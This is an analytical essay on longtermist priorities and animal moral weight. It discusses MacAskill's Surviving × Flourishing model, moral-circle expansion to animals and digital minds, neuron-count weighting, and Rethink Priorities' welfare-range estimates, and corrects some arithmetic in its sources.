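The most prominent longtermist has since moved some way toward Anthis's position. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill divides the value of the future into two parts. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or through a takeover by AI with worthless goals. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we do survive, as a share of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. The two multiply:

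**expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing**

MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. Multiplying them gives a future worth 8% of its potential. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Achieving the best feasible future whenever we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk of not surviving. Other figures in the essays show that the ratio is very sensitive to the inputs.

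| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put Flourishing below 1%. He now puts it at 5–10%, so he has become more optimistic about the quality of the future, though he also argues for more work on improving it.

These ratios compare the sizes of two problems but don't measure how much good an extra dollar would do. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable one. He claims only that work on it is "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. Flourishing also covers much more than the moral circle, including who owns resources in space and whether a small group seizes power, so the 36 is not a multiplier for animal advocacy.

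MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse suggest that a surviving civilization could fall far short because value may be the product of many factors. A society could then get almost everything right and still lose most of its potential through one mistake. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is a half but the expected product is only 1/32, or about 3%.

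Their examples include the moral circle. The suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. They expect digital beings to greatly outnumber biological ones, and think societies could give them too few rights or too many. Treating digital beings as property might wrong them even if they enjoy their work, while giving them all the vote could soon hand them control of society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. MacAskill says he has no good answer about which rights digital beings should have, but he expects societies to give them too few, partly because companies will train their systems not to ask for any.

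A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing. This is a fair complaint about the illustration, but the broader framework does allow bad futures and counts them under Flourishing. Because Flourishing is an average, it can hide them. Suppose half of the futures in which we survive are worth 40% of the best future and the other half are worth −20%. Flourishing is still 10%. If Surviving is 80%, making survival certain adds 2 percentage points, while turning the bad futures into empty ones adds 8. Anthis cares most about those bad futures. MacAskill takes them seriously but suspects that work on improving good futures is generally more valuable, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than terrible outcomes, and terrible outcomes to be hard to prevent.

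He and Trammell add a reason to discount the value of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%. The badly run world has a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. If you prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that you are in the badly run world. The future you saved is then worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% of the best in expectation, compared with the 10% you would have estimated beforehand.

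### Would wiser successors widen the circle anyway?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued against prioritizing long-term values, partly because values change as people reflect on them. If our descendants have far better advisers and much more time to think, perhaps they'll include hens and digital minds in their moral circle without our help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that better advice and more reflection will lead people to widen the moral circle. People could use a brilliant adviser only to get more of what they already want, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. People who start with different values and reflect in different ways may also end up further apart. Much past progress happened because excluded groups protested and went on strike, but chickens can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never complain.

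Gregory Lewis, who gave the Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish his argument, remained unconvinced by it. He pointed out that designers with a narrow moral circle might still build an AI that corrects their mistakes, while designers with a wide one could fail in many other ways. A wide circle is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome, though it could still make one more likely. For example, an AI that learns its values from people's preferences may value animals only as much as those people do.

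Trade is more promising than agreement. If most people care little about digital minds but could treat them better with little sacrifice, a minority that does care could pay the majority to do so. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person who cares about them hands over resources. Widening only some people's moral circles gives more beings protectors, but it also means more beings can be used in such threats, so it is safer alongside rules against them.

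### Would concern for hens extend to digital minds?

Anthis and Paez suggest that concern for farmed animals may lead people to care about future beings very unlike us. Their evidence is that some leading opponents of slavery, such as William Wilberforce, also founded animal protection groups, and that people who rank humans far above animals tend to show more prejudice against other humans. Both patterns might have a common cause, such as a general dislike of hierarchy or cruelty. If so, persuading people to care about farmed animals might not change their moral view of software.

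Lewis adds that effective altruists chose their animal campaigns to help as many animals as possible soon, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the same campaigns were also the best way to prevent digital suffering. Anthis answers that farmed animals are the closest present-day parallel to digital minds, since they are sentient, vast in number and ignored by most of society. He also thought that a new charity for digital minds would struggle to gain support. That second reason has weakened since 2018, now that at least one leading AI company employs someone to work on AI welfare, so people who mainly want to protect digital minds have a better case today for working on them directly.

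### Backlash and a vague target

Anthis accepts that advocacy can backfire, as when a confrontational protest turns people against animals' interests. Lewis had half-seriously proposed a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind to reach the people who build AI, but Anthis feared that such direct outreach would seem adversarial and provoke a backlash. He is less worried about resistance to the general idea, because nobody has ever told him they like to keep their moral circle small. But people can agree in principle without giving anything up, and he expects more opposition to including insects or simple programs.

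"Expand the circle" is also a poor instruction by itself. Anthis and Paez define a circle as having expanded if some beings that used to receive less than full consideration now receive more. Slightly more consideration for one species would qualify, even if other species received less. Anthis and Paez give the example of a society that drops one group of 1,000 individuals from its circle and adds two groups of 100, which leaves it with one more group but 800 fewer individuals.

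The moral circle can also expand too far, since every being added by mistake takes resources from those with a real claim. Anthis and Paez reply that societies have wrongly excluded beings far more often than they have wrongly included them. That record is a good reason to lean toward including hens, but it is weaker evidence about digital minds, which could multiply quickly and claim a share of all resources.

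More specific goals avoid some of these problems. Anthis and Paez suggest campaigning for the legal personhood of animals, which could set a precedent for artificial minds. They also suggest making sure that the people who direct AGI development consider all sentient beings. MacAskill proposes that laws on AI rights expire after a fixed period unless legislators renew them, so that an early mistake in either direction doesn't become permanent.

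## Weighing animals by their number of neurons

To judge whether the world is good on balance, MacAskill needs to decide how much a hen counts relative to a human. In *What We Owe the Future* he weights them by their number of neurons, which he calls a very rough heuristic.

He argues that because conscious pain results from activity in certain neurons, it shouldn't matter whether those neurons are spread across four hundred chickens or all belong to one human. A chicken has about 200 million neurons and a human over 80 billion, so four hundred chickens have about as many neurons as one human. By the same rule, a honeybee, with 960,000 neurons, gets about 1/83,000 of a human's moral weight.

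### Farmed animals

People kill 79 billion land vertebrates a year for food, by MacAskill's count, which appears in Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* (2022). The neuron comparison instead uses the number of animals alive at any one time. This is the right choice because welfare builds up over time and most farmed animals die young. People kill 69 billion chickens a year, but only 25 billion are alive at once, so the average chicken lives about four months. Comparing all 69 billion with the human population would treat each chicken as if it had lived all year.

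MacAskill concludes that humans outweigh farmed animals by thirty to one, a result he says surprised him. Readers can roughly reproduce the calculation from the neuron counts in João Fabiano's *Vertebrate neuron counts*, one of the book's supplementary reports.

| | Alive at one time (billions) | Neurons each (billions) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 25 | 0.22 | 5.5 |
| Cattle | 1.5 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
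| Pigs | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Sheep | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Farmed fish | 100 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| **All farmed animals** | | | **25** |
| **Humans** | 8 | 80 | **640** |

The ratio is 640 ÷ 25, or about 26 to one. Using MacAskill's own estimate of 20 million neurons per fish, instead of 50 million, lowers the farmed total to 22 and raises the ratio to about 29 to one. That is probably close to how he got thirty.

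The table corrects Fabiano's figure for sheep from 3.1 million neurons to 3.1 billion. He had no count for sheep, so he used the one for the springbok, an antelope with a brain of similar size. He must have meant billions, since he lists 4.4 million neurons for a 16-gram gecko. Using the misprinted figure would remove sheep from the sum almost entirely and raise the two ratios to 29 and 34.

The cattle figure also comes from another species, the greater kudu, whose brain weighs 308 grams, compared with 480 for a cow's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who has counted neurons in many species, projected only about 3 billion for a cow, which raises the ratios to 32 and 37. The estimate for farmed fish may be too low, which would reduce the ratios. Fabiano bases it on the brown ghost knifefish, which weighs 10 grams, although he puts the average farmed fish at 67.5 grams and adult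 carp and salmon usually weigh a kilogram or more. If each farmed fish has 100 million neurons, humans have only about 21 times as many neurons in total as farmed animals. These differences don't undermine MacAskill's conclusion that humans have far more neurons than the animals they farm, but "thirty" is more exact than the data allow.

Farmed animals could still make the combined well-being of humans and farmed animals negative, because MacAskill considers farmed animals' well-being clearly negative. He says this would be the case if chickens and fish suffer at least forty times as intensely as the average human is happy. That is less extreme than it sounds if average human happiness is mild. For example, the ratio would be forty if people were on average at 2% of the happiness their brains allow and a caged hen were at 80% of the suffering hers allows.

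The exact threshold is hard to reproduce. Chickens and fish contribute 10.5 to the table, or 7.5 with the smaller fish count. If they were the only farmed animals with bad lives, they would have to suffer 61 to 85 times as intensely as people are happy. If cattle, pigs and sheep suffer just as intensely, 26 to 29 times is enough.

### Wild fish and wild lives

MacAskill reports that wild fish have, in total, 17 times as many neurons as humans. Fabiano's shares imply a higher ratio of about 23, since he assigns 91.3% of all living vertebrates' neurons to fish and 4% to humans. He warns that his research was ongoing and that his numbers may differ from those in printed copies of the book.

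Other estimates are higher still. Browning and Veit give an upper figure of 10¹⁵ aquatic vertebrates, which at 20 million neurons each would have about 31 times as many neurons as humanity. Ray (2017), in *How many neurons are there?*, multiplied the approximate brain mass of each kind of fish by the density of neurons in a zebrafish brain and by the size of the population. This gave between 4.2 × 10²² and 1.4 × 10²³ neurons, or roughly 66 to 219 times the human total.

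These estimates differ so much partly because scientists have counted neurons in very few fish, most of them tiny. Fabiano uses the bluestreak cleaner wrasse as his typical fish. It weighs 3.5 grams, fairly close to his average of 5.7 grams for fish that live more than 200 meters down, which make up the overwhelming majority. Researchers counted about 40 million cells in the wrasse's brain, and Fabiano assumes that half of them, 20 million, were neurons. Using the knifefish instead would make his total for wild fish two and a half times as large.

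For MacAskill's question, though, it matters more whether fish have good lives. If fish together have 17 times as many neurons as people, their lives would cancel out all human well-being even if they were, on average, only a seventeenth as bad per neuron as human lives are good. MacAskill finds it hard to tell whether most wild fish, especially prey fish, have lives worth living, and he leaves the same question open for wild animals generally.

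Human activity has probably reduced the populations of wild vertebrates and invertebrates over the last forty years, though the evidence is limited and somewhat conflicting. MacAskill thinks it plausible, though uncertain, that wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing. If they are, a decline that most people regard as a great loss would be an improvement from the animals' own point of view, a conclusion he calls dizzying.

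Fabiano leaves out invertebrates because a wider survey wasn't feasible. He also suggests that high intelligence and sentience may have evolved only in vertebrates, though he admits that his method neglects octopuses. Wild invertebrates probably have the vast majority of the world's neurons, so anyone who thinks insects might feel something has to add a very large and very uncertain number to the total.

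### Capacity for well-being or moral status?

MacAskill and Fabiano use neuron counts to measure different things. MacAskill treats the count as a proxy for capacity for well-being, so that an animal with fewer neurons can feel less. Fabiano treats it as a proxy for intelligence, and intelligence as a proxy for moral status. He says cognitive capacity is perhaps the most cited ground of moral status, and that experts consider neuron count the best available proxy for intelligence. He accepts that behavior and brain anatomy would often give a better estimate for a particular species, but nobody could study every vertebrate species that way.

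In the formula for moral importance, MacAskill's discount lowers the intensity of the animal's feelings, while Fabiano's lowers its status multiplier. Either discount alone gives the same result, but Singer could accept MacAskill's and not Fabiano's. Applying both would give a chicken 1/400 × 1/400, or 1/160,000, of a human's weight.

Elephants are a problem for both versions because they have about three times as many neurons as people. Taken at face value, the method would give one elephant the same moral weight as about three people.

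### Shriver's case against the proxy

*What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, which the philosopher Adam Shriver wrote for Rethink Priorities, is the most detailed criticism of the method. Shriver found surprisingly few explicit arguments that more neurons mean more moral weight, so he constructed and assessed the best ones he could. He assumes that only good and bad feelings matter morally, and takes this to mean that neurons could matter only by making feelings more intense.

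Shriver first illustrates the method with a choice between raising the welfare of ten humans and raising that of 5,000 chickens, in each case from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so a unit of chicken welfare counts for 1/390 as much as a unit of human welfare. The humans gain 10 × 2 = 20 units. Shriver credits the chickens with 12.82 units and says the humans should take priority, but he doesn't multiply by the two-point gain. The correct total is 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390, or about 25.6 units, which is more than the humans gain. The mistake doesn't affect his criticism of the method, but the corrected total shows that neuron weighting can favor chickens when there are enough of them.

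One argument for using neuron counts is that they fit what people already believe. Humans have more neurons than chimpanzees, which have more than dogs, which have more than chickens. Scott Alexander's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019) compared animals by the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, or its nearest equivalent. By that measure, one human equals 320 chickens, 53 cows or 38 pigs, which is fairly close to the 500, 50 and 35 in his survey. But the match fails badly for lobsters, where the neuron count equates one human with 160,000, and the larger replication of the survey equated one human with only 3 cows or 5 pigs. Alexander has since partially retracted the post.

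Shriver doubts that a match would prove much. Ranking animals by cuteness also puts chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp, and nobody thinks cuteness determines moral weight. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' summary of the work, who had helped to replicate Alexander's survey, adds that total brain size predicted the answers about as well as the number of cortical neurons did. With so few species that differ so much in almost every respect, the commenter argues, nearly any measure of brains will seem to predict the answers.

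A second argument is that the number of neurons measures how much information a brain can process. But processing also depends on the number of connections between neurons, the distance between neurons, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favor small brains, whose neurons are closer together and can sustain more activity for their size. Large animals also need extra neurons just to sense and move their bodies. A proper measure of processing capacity would have to include all of these factors, which nobody can currently measure for whole brains. As Rethink Priorities puts it, a more measurable metric is a less accurate one, so a proper measure would lose the main practical advantage of counting neurons.

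This objection is weaker than it looks if the other factors tend to rise with neuron count, because a proxy doesn't need to cause the thing it stands for. But Shriver's point still counts against exact multipliers such as 390, because the other factors could easily make the ratio several times larger or smaller.

#### Does more brain mean more pain?

Shriver next looks for direct evidence that having more neurons makes feelings stronger. In one study, healthy volunteers who received 20 minutes of painful stimulation on each of eight days developed more gray matter in several brain regions. But people with chronic pain usually have less brain volume in regions associated with pain. No general pattern connects the size of a region with the strength of the feeling.

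Brain activity doesn't support a simple rule either. In 2013 a team led by the neuroscientist Tor Wager trained a program to recognize from brain scans, with over 90% accuracy, whether a person was in acute physical pain. The program had to use decreases in activity in some areas as well as increases in others. Two people who rate their pain at 8 out of 10 can have very different scans, so researchers can't work out how much someone hurts by counting active neurons.

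Shriver acknowledges that the number of neurons varies little among humans compared with the 390-fold gap between humans and chickens. A relationship that doesn't show up among people might therefore still exist across species. The scans make it unlikely that each active neuron adds a fixed amount of pain, but they don't show that a brain with 200 million neurons can produce as much pain as one with 80 billion.

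Shriver argues against giving each neuron a little moral weight of its own, because the same neuron, receiving and sending the same signals, could belong to a circuit for pain, for pleasure or for something neutral. A neuron on its own is no more likely to be good than bad, so adding one shouldn't change the expected value of anything.

A defender of neuron counts could instead claim that neurons add capacity for feeling, while the whole system determines whether the feeling is good or bad. Shriver tests this claim with a network of eight neurons in which one neuron connects directly to another. He replaces that connection with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always triggers the next. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but does exactly what it did before, so it's hard to believe that it can suffer 62.5% more.

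Real brains prune neurons that do nothing useful, so an animal's extra neurons usually contribute something. The example doesn't rule out using neuron count as a rough proxy for moral weight in evolved animals. But it does show that moral weight depends on what neurons do, which a count measures only indirectly.

Some people don't share Shriver's intuition about redundancy. Another commenter on Rethink Priorities' summary imagines two robots in a room. One wants the light on and runs on a single server. The other wants it off and runs on a thousand servers that vote on every output, though the robot doesn't know this. The commenter would turn the light off, because the second robot's experience seems to happen a thousand times.

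A related idea is that a brain contains many conscious subsystems whose feelings never reach the part that talks. If the number of subsystems rises in proportion to the number of neurons, a human could have about 390 times as many as a chicken, and even a 10% chance of this would add the weight of 39 chickens to the human's expected weight. Shriver is wary of letting an unlikely hypothesis decide the matter, because other unlikely hypotheses would give more weight to animals with small brains. The writer Brian Tomasik, for example, has suggested that a simple animal might suffer more if pain activates a larger proportion of its neurons.

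#### Intelligence, thresholds and richness

Fabiano's argument has the most scientific literature behind it. It holds that having more neurons tends to go with greater intelligence, and greater intelligence with greater moral weight. Shriver questions both steps. Brain size is an unreliable guide to intelligence across species, and hardly anyone thinks that a more intelligent person's pain counts for more. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since a person can tell herself that the pain will be over soon and an animal perhaps can't.

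Neurons might instead matter because each ability that affects welfare requires a minimum number of them. Feeling pain, for example, seems to require some representation of the body and some way to register how bad the damage is. But bees, with under a million neurons, recognize objects with one sense after learning them with another, adapt to new problems and appear to play. If a particular ability matters morally, researchers can test for it directly, and the neuron count adds little.

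The last possibility is richness of experience. Two people might get the same joy from eating blueberries, although one notices far more in the taste and texture. If only feelings matter, the extra detail adds nothing by itself. A finer sense of how good or bad things are is more relevant, but Shriver cites the philosopher Henry Shevlin for two accounts of its effect. It might move the best and worst feelings further apart, or it might only add more steps between the same extremes. Only the first would give the animal a greater capacity for welfare, and Shriver sees no particular reason to favor that account.

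He also makes a general argument from how nerves work. One incoming signal may make a neuron certain to fire, another may make it slightly more likely to fire, and a third may inhibit it, so there is no fixed relation between the number of neurons sending signals and their effect. To survive, an animal has to rank its injuries and respond to the worst ones first. A small brain can do that as well as a large one, so there was no selection pressure for the total amount of pain to increase with the number of neurons.

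Shriver thinks using neuron counts is better than ignoring animals, but that using them alone probably biases the result toward humans. He would combine them in a single score with evidence about what each species can do. Rethink Priorities later estimated welfare ranges partly from such evidence. An economist or government analyst might object that neuron counts are available for far more species than, say, tests of learning. In reply to a similar comment, Rethink Priorities suggested that the best single proxy might be the encephalization quotient, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. It discounts small animals much less than neuron counts do, but it ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

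### Bigger experiences

Shriver's case depends heavily on his assumption that the number of neurons could matter only by affecting how intense experiences are. Trammell (2024) rejects this assumption in *Experience size*, and his argument is the best available defense of giving much more weight to larger brains. He proposes that experiences differ in size as well as intensity, and that a larger pain is worse than a smaller one of equal intensity.

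Closing one eye shrinks your visual field a little without dimming what remains. Trammell thinks the whole field of experience, including sounds and bodily sensations, can vary in size in the same way. An ache in both arms is worse than an equally intense ache in one because there is more pain. Likewise, an ice bath should be less bad for someone who has just lost an arm, if the missing arm causes no phantom sensations, since there is less of the body to feel cold. A fly might be miserable "from head to toe" and still have far less misery than a depressed human, because its field of experience is so small.

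Trammell's disagreement with Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on moral weight, is clearest in split-brain cases. Surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of fibers connecting the two halves of a patient's brain. Trammell and Fischer both think this produces two streams of experience, each containing the sensations from one side of the body. Let the badness of an ice bath for an intact person be 1.

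- Fischer thinks each half can suffer nearly as much as the whole did, perhaps 0.99, so the bath is now 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 times as bad.
- Trammell thinks each half has an experience about half the size, so the total is about 0.99.

Trammell finds it suspicious that a cut could nearly double the amount of suffering. If dividing a brain kept increasing its total capacity for welfare, dividing it into several small animals' brains would increase it further, yet a pile of disconnected neurons presumably has no such capacity. He thinks it is more natural for moral weight to rise faster than the number of neurons. The example of disconnected neurons isn't decisive, since the total could rise for the first few divisions and collapse later, but Fischer's answer is surprising.

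Tomasik has a good objection to weighing animals by their number of neurons. Stubbing your toe may activate more neurons than a fruit fly has, yet it is trivial to you, while a fatal shock is the most overwhelming thing in the fly's world. Perhaps pain should be weighed by how much of the mind it fills. Trammell replies that overwhelming a smaller mind is less bad. Attention may also work like a spotlight, so that once pain fills the lit area, more pain outside it makes little difference. Trammell considers this reasonable but doubts it, because if all of him except one arm were in an ice bath, he would still care about keeping that arm out. He adds that the lit area could differ in size between species.

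The idea of size answers Shriver's strongest evidence, because studies of pain intensity don't measure it. But it doesn't fully restore the case for counting neurons. Nobody knows how to measure the size of a chicken's experience, and the five redundant neurons in Shriver's chain wouldn't obviously make an experience larger. Trammell also allows that two aching arms might be only one and a half times as bad as one. He worries that people could use the idea to dismiss experiences unlike their own. For example, it would be a mistake to assume that deaf people have smaller experiences overall, because their other senses may become richer as their brains adapt. His argument makes a large gap between humans and chickens more plausible, but it doesn't support any particular number.

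### Square roots and logarithms

Someone who accepts neuron count as a proxy for moral weight still has to decide how quickly weight should rise with it. Sebo points out, in the Literary Hub extract from his book, that ten times as many neurons might mean five times as much welfare, or twenty times. A human has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken, so one human would equal about 66 chickens if welfare rises fivefold with each tenfold increase in neurons, and about 2,400 if it rises twentyfold.

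MacAskill once preferred a much flatter scale. Asked in a 2015 online question session whether he would rather save one horse-sized duck or a hundred duck-sized horses, he chose the horses. His best guess at the time was to weight animals by the logarithm of their neural mass, which gives a big brain only slightly more weight than a small one. He soon realized that this fitted his intuitions badly for insects. A logarithm of mass also depends on the unit. A 1,350-gram human brain gets 5.2 times the weight of a 4-gram chicken brain if you measure in grams, but only 1.7 times if you measure in milligrams. Counting neurons avoids this problem.

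The researcher Carl Shulman used this example in 2015 to show what such scales imply. He assumed 100,000 neurons for a typical insect, 200 million for a chicken and 3 billion for a cow, and asked how many insects would equal one chicken. The table adds a row for the square of the neuron count. It also applies each rule to the earlier comparison of humans with farmed animals, assuming 20 million neurons per fish. Shulman thought there were probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal, so the last column assumes 200,000 of them per animal.

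| Weight in proportion to | Humans ÷ farmed animals | Insects equal to one chicken | 200,000 insects, in chickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of neurons | about 700 | 4,000,000 | 0.05 |
| Neurons | 29 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Square root of neurons | 2.2 | 45 | about 4,500 |
| Logarithm of neurons | 0.09 | 1.7 | about 120,000 |

MacAskill's ratio of thirty to one therefore depends on moral weight rising in direct proportion to the number of neurons. If weight rises with the square root of that number, humans are only about twice as important as the animals they farm, and if it rises with the logarithm, farmed animals outweigh humans by about eleven to one.

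The people Shulman had in mind liked square roots and logarithms because these rules gave cows a modest advantage over chickens. He pointed out that the same rules give insects enormous weight, so farming's effects on wild insects would matter far more than its effects on farmed animals. Hardly any of those people accepted this conclusion. Proportional weighting leads to a milder version of the same result, even after discounting for the chance that insects feel nothing. In a survey of 13 philosophers and scientists, seven put the probability that insects can suffer between 20% and 50%. At 20%, the insects in the table are worth 20 chickens under proportional weighting, and they are worth less than one chicken only if the probability is below 1%.

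Without such a low probability, the chicken comes out ahead only if weight rises much faster than the number of neurons. With 200,000 insects per chicken, the two sides break even if weight is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power of about 1.6, or about 1.4 after the 20% discount. Trammell's argument favors a power above 1 but doesn't establish how far above. The estimates in Fischer's later book rise much more slowly than the number of neurons. Another commenter on Rethink Priorities' summary found that they roughly follow the number of neurons to the power of 0.188, which gives a chicken about a third of a human's capacity for welfare, instead of the 1/400 implied by a proportional weighting.

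## Estimating how much each species can suffer or enjoy

Fischer's figure for a chicken is far higher than MacAskill's because Fischer and his colleagues started from what animals can do and gave neuron counts only a small role. Their Moral Weight Project, which ran at Rethink Priorities from 2021 to 2023, estimated welfare ranges for 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. People who want to move charitable money toward animals now rely heavily on its estimates.

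Fischer's team designed the project for charities, many of which measure their results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Averting one DALY means giving someone an extra year of healthy life. To express a hen's gains in the same unit, Rethink Priorities made four assumptions:

1. People ought to maximize expected welfare (utilitarianism).
2. Welfare consists entirely of good and bad feelings (hedonism).
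3. Good and bad feelings of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts (symmetry).
4. Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them (unitarianism).

Only hedonism affects the estimates themselves, because it limits the comparison to how intense feelings can get. The other three matter when someone uses the estimates to choose between helping hens and helping people.

Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with invented numbers. In its example, human welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. A caged hen is halfway to her worst state, at −2.5, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. The difference is 1.25, and a year of human health is worth 50, so freeing a hen from her cage for a year averts 1.25 ÷ 50 = 0.025 DALYs. Forty hens would together gain as much as one person does from an extra year of healthy life.

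To show what happens when welfare ranges are asymmetric, Rethink Priorities uses a range of 0 to 100 for humans and −9 to 1 for hens, and says the reform is then worth 0.225 DALYs. The correct figure is a quarter of 9 divided by 100, or 0.0225, which is slightly less than before. If only the hens' range is asymmetric, the figure is 0.045.

The top of the human scale is the average welfare of a healthy person, not ecstasy. If the scale is symmetric, the bottom is only as bad as ordinary good health is good, so a year of normal life would offset a year of the worst suffering on the scale. Few people would accept that trade if the suffering were torture. Defining the scale this way makes it easy to convert welfare into DALYs, but it may leave out the worst suffering.

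### From traits to numbers

Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the team considered theories of what feelings are for. Feelings might carry urgent information about threats and opportunities, let an animal compare very different options, or help it learn. On each theory, animals with more complex concepts, decisions or emotions might have stronger feelings. The team searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 relevant traits, such as parental care, a self-concept and reversal learning, the ability to stop responding in a way that used to earn a reward.

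Duffy's technical document, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how the estimates were calculated. Reviewers rated whether each species has each trait on a scale from "likely no" to "likely yes." Each of 10,000 simulations draws a probability from the range for that rating, such as 75–100% for "likely yes," and uses it to determine at random whether the animal has the trait. If reviewers found no evidence, the trait counts as absent. Traits the team felt confident about count five times as much as the others. The simulation then divides the animal's total by a human's, assuming that humans have every trait.

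For example, suppose there are only four traits and an animal gets "likely yes," "lean yes," "lean no" and "unknown." On average it scores 0.875 + 0.625 + 0.375 + 0 = 1.875 out of 4, or 47% of the human total. If the first trait is one of the important ones, it scores 5.375 out of 8, or 67%.

Eight models turn these totals into welfare ranges. The simplest uses the ratio of the animal's total to the human total. Another cubes that ratio, so an animal with half the human total gets an eighth of the human range. The "undiluted experience" model assumes that animals unable to reason about their pain may feel it more strongly, and it can give them a larger range than ours. The team weighted the eight models equally and added neuron counts as a ninth. It left out a model in which every species has the same range, because critics could have accused the team of rigging the results.

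The team then made two adjustments. A small one allows for the chance that some species experience more time per second than people do, so anyone who also multiplies these estimates by subjective speed will partly count it twice. The larger one accounts for the probability of sentience. The team started from earlier guesses by three researchers, then raised a species' probability if it shows more of the relevant behaviors than humans perform unconsciously and lowered it if it shows fewer. If people can learn something without awareness, a fly's ability to learn it is weak evidence that the fly feels anything. To keep the update mild, the team used the fourth root of the ratio between the two counts, so an animal that shows twice as many of these behaviors as humans perform unconsciously is rated only 19% more likely to be sentient. Duffy calls the choice of exponent somewhat arbitrary.

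The table gives the published welfare ranges, with a human's set at 1, next to Duffy's probabilities of sentience.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability of sentience (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 97% |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 90% |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 78% |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 33% |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 42% |
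| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 33% |
| Crayfish | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 | 33% |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 31% |
| Crabs | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 | 31% |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 22% |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 4% |

The welfare ranges already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by that probability would count it twice. The ranges compare feelings at a single moment and leave out lifespan, so they don't imply that three chickens are worth one person.

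Fischer's team also finds it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but kept the result because it saw no principled way to change it. Most of the gap seems to come from the sentience adjustment, since dividing each species' median by its probability of sentience gives about 0.17 for both. Nobody had made an earlier guess at the probability that salmon are sentient, so the team used the one for crabs. With a chicken's probability of sentience, salmon would score about 0.15, roughly twice the bees' score.

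Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders and gives its actual views less precisely. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that pigs, chickens, carp and salmon have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of ours, and 60% confident that the invertebrates have ranges within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges. These confidence levels are modest enough that someone could reasonably think a chicken's range is a hundredth of a human's.

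### The book's revisions

Fischer and his colleagues revised the estimates for *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book from Oxford University Press. The publisher calls the book's results "tentative, proof-of-concept." Fischer says the basic method is unchanged and that Rethink Priorities now endorses only the book's figures, which don't cover larvae such as silkworms.

The book's average estimate for shrimp, 0.27, is about 40% higher than Duffy's earlier average of 0.19. The averages also rose for black soldier flies (from 0.044 to 0.073), carp (from 0.175 to 0.24) and chickens (from 0.33 to 0.40), but fell for pigs (from 0.48 to 0.44) and octopuses (from 0.35 to 0.27). People sometimes conclude that the shrimp estimate rose almost ninefold because they compare the book's average with the earlier median of 0.031, but a few very high values can pull an average far above the median.

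### A third or 1/410?

In Duffy's neuron model, a chicken's welfare range is 0.0024 of a human's. The published median is 136 times as large, mostly because of how the method is structured.

A score based on traits can hardly be as low as 1/410, a chicken's weight by neuron count. If 90 traits counted equally, an animal with just one of them would score 1/90 in the simplest model, more than four times as much. Even when the totals are cubed, a chicken scores as low as 1/410 only if its total is less than 14% of the human total.

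Averaging then limits the neuron model's effect. Without that model, the chicken's average range is 0.368. Giving the model's estimate of 1/410, or 0.0024, one-ninth of the weight lowers the average to (8 × 0.368 + 0.0024) ÷ 9, or about 0.327. Replacing that estimate with zero would barely change the result. Someone would have to be 87% confident that neuron counts are right to bring the average down to 0.05. Shriver's objections to neuron counts are good reasons not to be that confident, but they don't show that the other eight models are right.

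Carl Shulman thinks this kind of averaging largely predetermined the result. Suppose you are equally unsure whether a chicken has a third of a human's range or 1/400. If you set the human at 1, the chicken's average is 0.168, so a human equals about six chickens. If you set the chicken at 1, the human is worth 3 or 400, which averages about 200. The same uncertainty gives answers that differ by a factor of more than 30. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, and *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller 2024) discusses whether it applies to the project.

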